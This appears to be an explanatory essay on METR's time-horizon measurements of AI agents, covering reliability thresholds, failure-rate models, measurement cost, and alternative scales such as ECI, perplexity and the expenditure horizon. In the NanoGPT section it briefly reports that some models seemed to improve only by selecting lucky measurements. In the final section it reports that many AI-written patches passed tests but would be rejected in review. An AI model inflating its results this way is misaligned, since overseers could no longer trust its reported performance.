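A 50% success rate is too low a bar for work that nobody will check, but it can be good enough when a person reviews the results and discards the failures. Raising the bar to 80% lets METR's tasks measure stronger models for a while longer. Measuring horizons at 95% or 99% would require far more tasks and far fewer scoring errors.

### Marcus's objection

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, called this a red herring in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that the tasks were too easy only at an arbitrary 50% success level. If METR required 80% success, the same tasks would leave plenty of room to measure further progress,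 and requiring 95% would leave even more. He added that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address it.

METR's own figures support his point about headroom. Its 50% horizon for Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with a wide interval, but its 80% horizon was three hours and six minutes, and TH1.1 has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. The gap was proportionally wider for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon on the older suite was four hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Someone who needed it to succeed 80% of the time instead of half could therefore give it tasks only about a tenth as long.

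METR chose 50% because this level is the easiest to estimate, since agents have plenty of both passes and failures there. An estimate of the 99% horizon would depend on a handful of failures.

A low success rate can also be useful in practice. A reader commenting on Marcus's essay pointed out that many developers run an agent, review the results and keep only the successes. For them, 50% success on long tasks is a big help. When the output goes straight to a customer, the same rate is a disaster, and the commenter thought such uses needed 95% to 99.9%.

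An agent that succeeds half the time can still save a person time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking the agent's attempt takes r hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task, delegating takes them r + (1 − p)T hours on average, so it saves time whenever p is greater than r/T. For a ten-hour task with a one-hour check, a 50% success rate cuts the person's average work from ten hours to six, and even a 20% success rate saves an hour. But if the check takes six hours, a 50% success rate raises the average to 11 hours.

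This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

The person could run the agent again instead of redoing a failed task. *Agent economics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that retrying quickly becomes expensive as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 50% chance at a one-hour task and its chance halves with each further hour, it needs two attempts on average for a one-hour task, four for a two-hour task and 16 for a four-hour task. The cost of human work grows only in proportion to the task's length. Retrying also doesn't help on tasks that the agent fails every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

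### The 80% horizon comes from the same curve

Reporting the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon adds no evidence, because METR takes both from the same curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the results on short and long tasks separately. Kwa warns that better performance on long tasks can therefore lower an agent's 80% horizon.

For example, two agents attempt equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, and a logistic curve is fitted to each agent's results.

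| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tasks passed | 90% | 90% |
| One-hour tasks passed | 50% | 50% |
| Four-hour tasks passed | 10% | 40% |
| 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 108 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 25 minutes | 21 minutes |

Agent B is much better at four-hour tasks and no worse at anything else, but its 80% horizon is shorter. The curve has to fall more gently to fit B's successes on the four-hour tasks, which lowers the predicted success rate on the 15-minute tasks from 90% to 84%.

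Failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve, as they did for Opus 4.6. Such failures may explain part of the large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for measuring high success rates, but says METR has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. In the original paper, the doubling times were 212 and 213 days. This similarity is informative because METR fitted a separate slope for each model, which allowed the two trends to diverge. But it is weak evidence about the 99% horizon, which METR has not measured. If the trends do match at higher success rates, Marcus's objection applies to how long a task an agent can handle reliably, and much less to how fast that length is growing.

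Requiring a higher success rate doesn't make the tasks more realistic, so Witkin warns that people may read too much into even the 80% figures.

### Ord's half-life

If researchers knew how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, they could calculate its 99% horizon from its 50% horizon without measuring it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple rule for this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

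**S(t) = 2^(−t/h)**

Here S(t) is the chance of success at a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord thought a rule like this would make sense if a long task is a chain of smaller ones and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

Under this rule, the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. With a seven-month doubling time, horizons take about two years to grow tenfold, so each nine would arrive about two years after the last.

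METR's logistic curve has a different shape. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.20 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.005 times the 50% horizon. The table applies each rule to METR's 50% horizons for three models and compares the predicted 80% horizons with METR's figures.

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Predicted by constant failure rate | Predicted by logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
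|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older suite) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | At least 5 hours 9 minutes | At least 3 hours 14 minutes |

Ord's rule came close to METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data he used. For Opus 4.5, it predicts an 80% horizon more than three times as long as METR's. The logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 is closer, but its prediction is still twice METR's.

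Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is very uncertain, so it also helps to estimate it from the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon of 27 minutes is right, a constant failure rate implies a 50% horizon of one hour and 24 minutes. That is below METR's 95% interval of one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 implies two hours and 14 minutes, which is inside the interval. The two horizons are therefore stronger evidence against a constant failure rate than against a slope of 0.6.

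METR's two horizons for Opus 4.5 don't show that the logistic shape is correct, because METR calculated both from a logistic curve fitted to the model's results. A slope of about 0.41 reproduces them exactly, but any two horizons fit some logistic curve. A fair test would fit each kind of curve to the individual passes and failures.

### Do agents become more reliable as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) ran a test of this kind in a blog post, using a curve from survival analysis called the Weibull distribution. When the curve's shape parameter is 1, the failure rate stays constant during a task, which gives Ord's rule. Below 1 the rate falls, and above 1 it rises.

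Every model had a value below 1. Leading models mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had a value of about 0.37. Hamilton interprets this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. AI agents also seem to become less likely to fail as they progress through a task, but the drop is smaller than it is for people.

This convinced Ord, who withdrew his view that a constant failure rate was the most likely explanation in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). If the failure rate falls during a task, agents do better than his original rule predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones. Their 99% horizons are then probably even shorter than one-seventieth of their 50% horizons.

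Ord had expected Opus 4.5's shape parameter to be close to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Hamilton's estimate was instead similar to those for other agents. Ord suspected that there was too little data on any one model.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one. Each curve fitted better for seven models, and the logistic curve had a slight advantage overall. The two agree closely at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the evidence is, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve makes the 99% horizon about one-twentieth as long (15 seconds instead of five minutes, for example). Hamilton thinks telling the curves apart on very easy tasks could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

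Later that year, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) challenged the argument that agents become more reliable during a task. It shows that a curve of success against task length isn't enough to determine how the failure rate changes within a task, because tasks also differ from one another. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. The agent then passes about 49% of one-hour tasks. If it had the same constant failure rate on all tasks, that result would imply that it passes about 6% of four-hour tasks. It passes 35%, because it still does well on the easier kind. Anyone looking only at the overall curve would conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, although its failure rate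 never changes within any task.

Real tasks seem to differ in this way. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished work. Average scores in software engineering fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, they fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon on a logistic curve, the failure rate within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is less than a tenth of the 50% horizon, so its curve is consistent with all three. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which is correct.

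Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of a two-hour task, because both involve two hours in which something can go wrong. If the failure rate falls during a task, the single two-hour run is safer, because its second hour is less dangerous than its first. If the failure rate rises, the two one-hour runs are safer. Zhao expresses this as:

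**P₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)**

P₂(t) is the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed, and k is the shape parameter within a task. When k is 1, the multiplier 2^(1/k) is 2, as in the example. The multiplier is larger than 2 if the failure rate falls during the task, and smaller than 2 if it rises.

In METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose 95% interval for the multiplier was entirely above 2, so the repeated runs provide no clear evidence that agents become more reliable during a task. For all five of the strongest models in TH1.0, the interval was entirely below 2, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. This held even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times. The evidence from TH1.1 is weaker. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below 2.

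Another analysis, which Zhao cites, supports the same conclusion. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

The multiplier can be below 2 even if agents don't get worse as they go. If an agent could always do some tasks and never do others, two runs would succeed as often as one, and the multiplier would be 1. METR's data come fairly close to this pattern, so the result may mainly reflect how weakly human time correlates with difficulty for agents. Zhao accepts that this is possible. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. The paper is new, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and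 results personally.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task. Until they do, there is no reliable rule for converting a 50% horizon into a 99% one, so METR would have to measure the 99% horizon directly.

### Why high success rates are expensive to measure

The cost of a direct measurement follows from the standard error of the success rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), for n independent tasks of about the same length. On METR's curve, each doubling of task length changes the success rate by about b × p(1 − p), where b is the slope. Dividing the standard error by this change gives the error in the horizon, measured in doublings:

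**error = 1 / (b √(n p(1 − p)))**

The error is smallest at p = 0.5, so 50% is the easiest level to measure. With 30 tasks and a slope of 0.6, the error is about 0.6 doublings, or a factor of 1.5. The third column of this table gives the number of tasks needed for the same precision at higher success rates. The last column shows what happens if 2% of the tasks at every length are broken and fail every solution.

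| Success rate | Horizon, if the 50% horizon is 16 hours | Tasks needed for equal precision | Effect of 2% broken tasks on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 30 | 5% shorter |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 47 | 11% shorter |
| 95% | 32 minutes | 158 | 45% shorter |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 758 | Falls to zero |

Measuring an 80% horizon takes about 1.5 times as many tasks as measuring a 50% horizon, but measuring a 99% horizon takes 25 times as many as the 50% horizon. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. By the formula, 300 tasks would leave an error of about a factor of two. If an agent passed all 300, we could also be 95% confident that its true success rate was at least 99%.

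METR has far fewer tasks than that. The original suite had 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Covering one minute to 16 hours in fourfold ranges like that one would take five ranges and about 1,500 tasks, but TH1.1 has 228 in total. Kwa wants the tasks to be diverse because an agent with a 99% success rate fails only on rare kinds of problem, which a suite of similar tasks could easily miss.

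At METR's hourly rates, timing four people on each of 300 one-hour tasks would cost $60,000 to $120,000 before bonuses. For 300 16-hour tasks, the cost would be about $1 million to $2 million. For current models, METR would mostly need very short tasks, which it says are harder to design and to time reliably.

Even a large suite wouldn't help if too many solutions were graded wrongly. If every solution to 2% of the tasks is marked wrong, no agent can score above 98%, however short the tasks are. Kwa points out that every model's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero. METR's logistic curve would still give a 99% horizon above zero, because it always approaches 100% for very short tasks, but the broken tasks would largely determine its value. To avoid this, the share of grading errors has to be far below 1%. That standard is hard to meet. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found flaws in a much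 larger share of the tasks, even after experts had screened them.

Marcus is therefore right that a higher bar leaves room to measure stronger models. At 95% or 99%, METR would no longer run out of tasks that are hard enough, but it would need hundreds of sound tasks to estimate the success rate reliably, and it now has a few dozen.

The sampling problem is much milder at 80%, but the ceiling is also closer. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would reach 16 hours after about 2.4 doublings, which would take seven to ten months at the doubling times METR found for models since 2023 and since 2024. An agent with an 80% horizon of 16 hours would fail one in five 16-hour tasks. TH1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so the agent's 80% horizon could depend on a single failure.

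## Can longer tasks or other scales restore the measurement?

Longer tasks can restore the measurement for a while, but at the recent pace of AI improvement METR would need tasks about ten times as long every year, and timing people on longer tasks costs more. Other scales cost less or stay useful for longer, but each lacks something that made the time horizon attractive, usually the familiar unit or the comparison with people.

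### Why long tasks are scarce

The most obvious expense is paying people to attempt the tasks so that they can be timed. The table below shows the cost per task if four people attempt each one at METR's reported pay of $50 to $100 an hour, before bonuses. It also shows the cost of a set of thirty tasks, which is enough to measure a 50% horizon to within a factor of about 1.5. The last column is based on the assumption that the best horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, and has doubled every 3.6 months since.

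| Human time of each task | Timing one task | Timing thirty tasks | Horizon reaches this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | $3,200–6,400 | $96,000–192,000 | March 2026 |
| A working week (40 hours) | $8,000–16,000 | $240,000–480,000 | August 2026 |
| A working month (160 hours) | $32,000–64,000 | $1.0–1.9 million | March 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | $400,000–800,000 | $12–24 million | April 2028 |

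The tasks would start to run short before those dates, because METR needs some tasks well above an agent's horizon. If it wants some that are four times as long, each date comes about seven months earlier. A set whose longest tasks take one working month would then start to run short in August 2026.

A year-long task also takes at least a year to time, and the best horizon would grow tenfold while the baseliners worked. People who give up after several months still have to be paid, even though METR's method gets no usable time from them. Baseliners would also have to work without AI assistance throughout. If they used it, the recorded times would shrink as AI improved, so the agents being measured would be changing the scale used to measure them.

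METR pays to time humans on the tasks only once, but it has to run agents on them again for every new model. Long tasks also make it harder to decide how much each agent may spend. In a note proposing a cost-based measure, METR (2026) says the budget becomes important if an agent is still making progress after spending about as much as human labor would cost. For a month-long task at baseliners' wages, that amount is $8,000 to $16,000 per run. At that budget, six runs of each of thirty tasks would cost $1.4 million to $2.9 million per model.

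Longer tasks are also harder to score. A program can easily check whether a script converts a file correctly, but a month of software work can end in many acceptable designs, some much easier to maintain than others. Tests written in advance may reject a good design or accept a bad one. METR says on its results page that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an algorithm. But if a reviewer needed one day per submission, grading those same 180 runs would take 180 days.

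It isn't clear what a self-contained task lasting several months would be. Most projects of that length involve other people, changing requirements and decisions about what to work on next. Task designers can remove these by fixing the goal and supplying everything in advance, but then they have made some of the hardest decisions themselves. The remaining work may take a long time but, like the thousand separate mathematics problems, not be a long task in METR's sense.

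Human completion time also measures something different on longer tasks. METR wants the time a skilled newcomer would take, but someone who spends six months on a project is a newcomer for only the first part of it. The time for a six-month task therefore mostly reflects how fast someone works once they know the project, while the time for a two-hour task reflects how fast they can get oriented. A doubling may not mean the same thing at both ends of the scale.

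Other benchmark makers could share the expense by recording how long people take to complete the tasks in their benchmarks, who those people are, and what they normally earn. METR could then pool the results. This would help most with tasks that take a few hours or days, which many groups can afford to build, and much less with tasks that take several months.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its results with the TH2 tasks on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Using TH1.1 and TH2 together, Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is between METR's TH1.1 figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

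This is good evidence that agents keep improving on tasks beyond the old ceiling. The precision of the measured pace depends partly on the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. If the estimates for the new tasks are consistently too high or consistently too low, the error mainly affects the newest models' results and so changes the slope of the trend.

Suppose horizons appear to double every 3.6 months for three years, or ten times in all, but the time estimates for the longest tasks are twice what they should be. The newest horizon should then be half as long, which leaves nine doublings and a true doubling time of four months. Over a single year, the same error would reduce 3.3 doublings to 2.3 and lengthen the doubling time to 5.1 months. A fairly large error in the long tasks therefore has little effect on a trend that spans both task sets, but it can make a claim about the latest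 year unreliable.

The new tasks could also distort the scale in a way that timing people wouldn't fix. If a suite's 40-hour tasks mostly require more of the same steps as its ten-hour tasks, agents would find them hardly any harder, and a small improvement could raise an agent's horizon from ten hours to 40. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar range, between two and 30 minutes, in which tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. They recommend reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots of human time against difficulty for AI, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. METR's update includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics and a section of robustness checks. It also models a separate index, MCI, so METR's account of progress no longer depends on time horizons alone.

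The update's full title says that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure", which fits the arithmetic above. Unless TH2 has many sound tasks that take people months, METR probably has about a year before the strongest agents again pass nearly every task, and less if the 3.6-month pace understates recent progress.

### Tests of judgment

METR also tried work that no scoring program can check. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

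The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR now calls newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Both statements could be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. A design might be coherent enough to pass as a competent proposal without being one that METR would run. On that reading, the models have improved noticeably even though METR still can't use their designs. "Borderline above the bar" is therefore not good evidence that models can now design useful evaluations.

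Tests like these have plenty of room to measure stronger models, but they have trouble measuring early progress. If METR counted only useful designs, last year's models and this year's would both score zero, so the count wouldn't show any improvement between them. Graded ratings can detect a change earlier, but they depend on experts, who may disagree or become stricter over time. METR could check for this by having the same people rate old and new designs together without knowing which model produced them.

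Philosophical arguments raise another problem because they have no answer key. A test has to use some human standard for how good an argument is, and a model's answer that departs from that standard may be wrong or may be right about something people missed. This matters little while models are clearly worse than people, but it would become serious if models caught up.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move toward more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. That seems right, because although these tests may keep their headroom longer than TH2 does, drawing a trend line as steady as the one for coding would take years of consistent ratings.

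### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another approach is to stop building one ever-longer suite and combine the benchmarks that already exist. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the questions. In simplified form, the relationship is:

**logit s = a (C − D)**

Here s is a model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how sharply scores rise with capability. METR's formula has almost the same form, but uses the logarithm of human time in place of D.

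The method works because some models have scores on both an easy benchmark and a hard one. Suppose a is 1 for both, and an older model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one. The logit of 0.5 is 0 and the logit of 0.05 is about −2.9, so the hard benchmark is about 2.9 units more difficult. If a newer model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its capability is about 2.9 units above the older model's, even if nobody tested it on the easy one. A third benchmark can extend the scale again.

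Each extension needs models with informative scores on both benchmarks. If the older model had scored zero on the hard benchmark, the data would show only that the benchmark was much harder, not how much harder. This can easily happen on a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose so fast that relatively few models may fall in the range where a link between benchmarks would be most precise.

The index also assumes that one kind of capability explains most of the scores. If a company trains a model heavily on coding and most of the unsaturated benchmarks test coding, the index will overstate that model's general capability. According to Infobae, METR similarly warned that Anthropic's internal benchmark index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

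The biggest drawback of Epoch AI's scale is that its points don't correspond to any amount of work, so a reader can learn that one model is ten points ahead of another but not how much more work that lead represents. Only differences on the scale affect the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, and so is the size of a point. Epoch AI set both by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

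Forecasters have therefore converted ECI scores back into time horizons. In the past, each doubling of the 80% horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes, so at that rate a model scoring ten points higher would have one of about 12 hours. The next table shows how this estimate changes with the number of points per doubling.

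| ECI points above Mythos Preview | 4 points per doubling | 5 points per doubling | 6 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 hours | 6.2 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 10 | 18 hours | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| 20 | 99 hours | 50 hours | 31 hours |

Close to the models METR has measured, the choice makes little difference, but at 20 points the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest. Checking which column is right would require giving the models long tasks, which the conversion was supposed to avoid. Researchers could estimate the relationship between ECI and time horizon only where METR's suite still worked, and it may not hold beyond that range. If long tasks require something that most benchmarks don't test, such as keeping track of a project for weeks, ECI could keep rising while the true horizon grew much more slowly.

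*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolating METR's horizons from ECI scores dramatically overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. For comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's internal research tasks of two to four hours in October. But the conversion from ECI scores could predict METR's own results correctly and still fail for OpenAI's internal work, if that work is harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length. The essay therefore gives a good reason not to read a converted horizon as the length of real jobs, but it doesn't show that the conversion fails on the kind of task forecasters fitted it to.

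ECI will probably keep its headroom for longer than any single suite, since Epoch AI can add new hard benchmarks as they appear without paying anyone to spend months on a task. But its precision for the best models depends on the few benchmarks they haven't saturated. If many of those contain broken problems, as the SWE-bench sets did, ECI will have the same trouble separating strong models.

### Perplexity

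OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a scale that doesn't use tasks at all. It measures how well a base model, meaning a model that has not yet had any training beyond predicting text, predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next one. The usual measure is the average loss:

**L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ**

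Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

This measure is precise, needs no human baseliners, and changes smoothly as models improve. Pachocki wants AI companies to use it for comparisons and shared safety standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure of progress. But he points out that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, and so leaves out at least half of what matters.

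By OpenAI's own numbers, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's 50% horizon for OpenAI's models grew about a hundredfold, from around 3.5 minutes to about six hours. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, especially the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity then improved a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, but it would have been almost useless for tracking agents between 2023 and 2025.

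Average loss and perplexity are awkward to compare across companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other divides it into 800 longer tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, but the choice of test text still matters, since a model trained on more code will predict code better.

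Measuring perplexity doesn't require a supply of unsolved tasks, but it does require text that models haven't seen, which can run out. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of such text, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the resulting graph is a measurement artifact. Perplexity also has a lower limit, because nobody can predict every word a person will write next. It may have years of headroom as a measure of pretraining. Its more basic defect as a replacement for the time horizon is that nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at a given perplexity.

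### Counting dollars instead of hours

METR's own alternative, the expenditure horizon from July 2026, still compares agents with people, but in money instead of time. It is the budget at which an agent and human experts would improve something by the same amount. The agent would achieve more than the experts with a smaller budget, and less with a larger one.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible. METR (2026) had singled it out in April because it resembles real AI research and has a long public record of contributions, which helps in estimating the human effort behind them. Contributors credited AI agents in four of the recent contributions.

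The first step is to find out what progress costs when people make it. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400. A language model that estimated the effort behind past contributions gave a roughly similar result, and METR rounded the cost to $2,500. The second step is to let an agent work on the problem, recording its improvement as its spending rises. If G(x) is the agent's percentage improvement after spending x dollars, the expenditure horizon is the value of x at which:

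**G(x) = x / 2,500**

Suppose an agent improves the training time by 1.2% after spending $1,000 and then finds nothing more. If people would need to spend $3,000 for the same improvement, the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. If a wasteful harness had doubled the agent's costs, it would have reached 1.2% at $2,000, and its horizon would still be $3,000. That is reassuring because METR thinks its harness was inefficient, with experiments making up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The estimate of human costs affects the horizon more. If a 1% improvement actually costs people $5,000, this agent's horizon doubles to $6,000. The horizon of every other agent that levels off in the same way would also double, so their ranking would stay the same.

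The idea depends on agents running out of improvements faster than people do. METR explains this with a model of apple picking. An agent picks the apples it can reach quickly and then gets stuck, and running it again doesn't get more. People pick more slowly but can reach more of the apples.

METR started six agents from the 78th record in the contest, a training time of 85.56 seconds. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At METR's human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of 1.2%, or about one second. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but the improvement disappeared when METR retested their final versions, because the models had been selecting lucky measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, although METR judged that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

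These are small amounts next to what people have put into the contest, and METR concludes that agents working alone weren't dramatically speeding up progress on NanoGPT. The conclusion doesn't cover people working with agents, which METR didn't measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* calls this omission perhaps the biggest limitation, since people and AI working together is the most common arrangement. The article adds that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8, and suggests that the newer model's better exploration could help in the speedrun too. If so, the July results may already be out of date.

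The expenditure horizon avoids two weaknesses of the time horizon. It uses the size of the improvement, whereas a 2% pass mark would have counted gains of 1% and 1.5% as the same failure. It also makes the budget part of the result. But it works only where progress is a single number that researchers can check cheaply, and where improvements come fairly steadily. Many important parts of research have neither property. Converting the result back into time is possible but awkward. At $150 an hour, $3,000 buys 20 hours of labor, but much of the agents' money went on experiments rather than anything like labor.

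The speedrun has no maximum score. By some measures, contestants have made training about 700 times as efficient since GPT-2, so METR expects many improvements remain. But once agents have contributed the improvements they are good at finding, the next agent has fewer of them left to find and gets a shorter horizon, even if it is just as capable. METR could start from an older record, but newer models may have seen the later solutions in training. It also doesn't know whether OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their models on this contest. Ideally, it would use several different problems. The NanoGPT figures may therefore be useful for only a few generations of models, but the method could keep working as long as METR can find new problems.

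The expenditure horizon would no longer exist, though, if agents' returns no longer diminished faster than people's, because the two curves would never cross. METR would then report how much agents spend for each further 1% of efficiency, as it now does for people. If this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

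## Do long horizons on tests carry over to real work?

Long horizons on tests carry over only partly to real work. Agents succeed at longer real tasks than they did in early 2026, but code reviews and records from inside AI companies both suggest that their horizons are several times shorter on real work than on tests. The evidence that this gap exists is much stronger than the evidence that it is growing.

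### What the tests leave out

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for judgment. The agent doesn't have to work with other agents or compete against them. Few tasks require it to economize on a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

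Suppose a shop wants its website to load faster. An employee has to find out how much the extra speed is worth, coordinate with colleagues who are editing the same code, and avoid breaking the checkout page, which would lose sales. In a test version of this job, the agent would get a private copy of the site and a target loading time. It could break the copy repeatedly, as long as the final version passed.

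METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes similar limits in its machine learning research problems, which are smaller than real research projects and have clearer goals and quicker feedback. Agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as human experts. On one problem, two early models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each found a better solution than any of the nine experts did. An agent that can test an idea in minutes can make up for weak judgment by trying many ideas, but this helps much less when each trial takes a week.

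Kwa and colleagues also rated every task of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness factors", meant to capture some of the ways real work differs from test tasks. No model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making this the headline result, since the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

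The 30% figure doesn't show how much messiness alone matters, because messier tasks may also be longer. The models in that study are also old now. Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks, so the two groups differed more in the level of their scores than in their growth. Some features of real work may even help agents, such as being able to ask someone what an unclear request means.

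### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Automatic scoring is the easiest of these differences to study, because people can review work that a program has already accepted. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed.

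Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes written by human developers to review. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR treated 68% as the human standard and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under human review (standard error 2.7 points). Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the reported problem.

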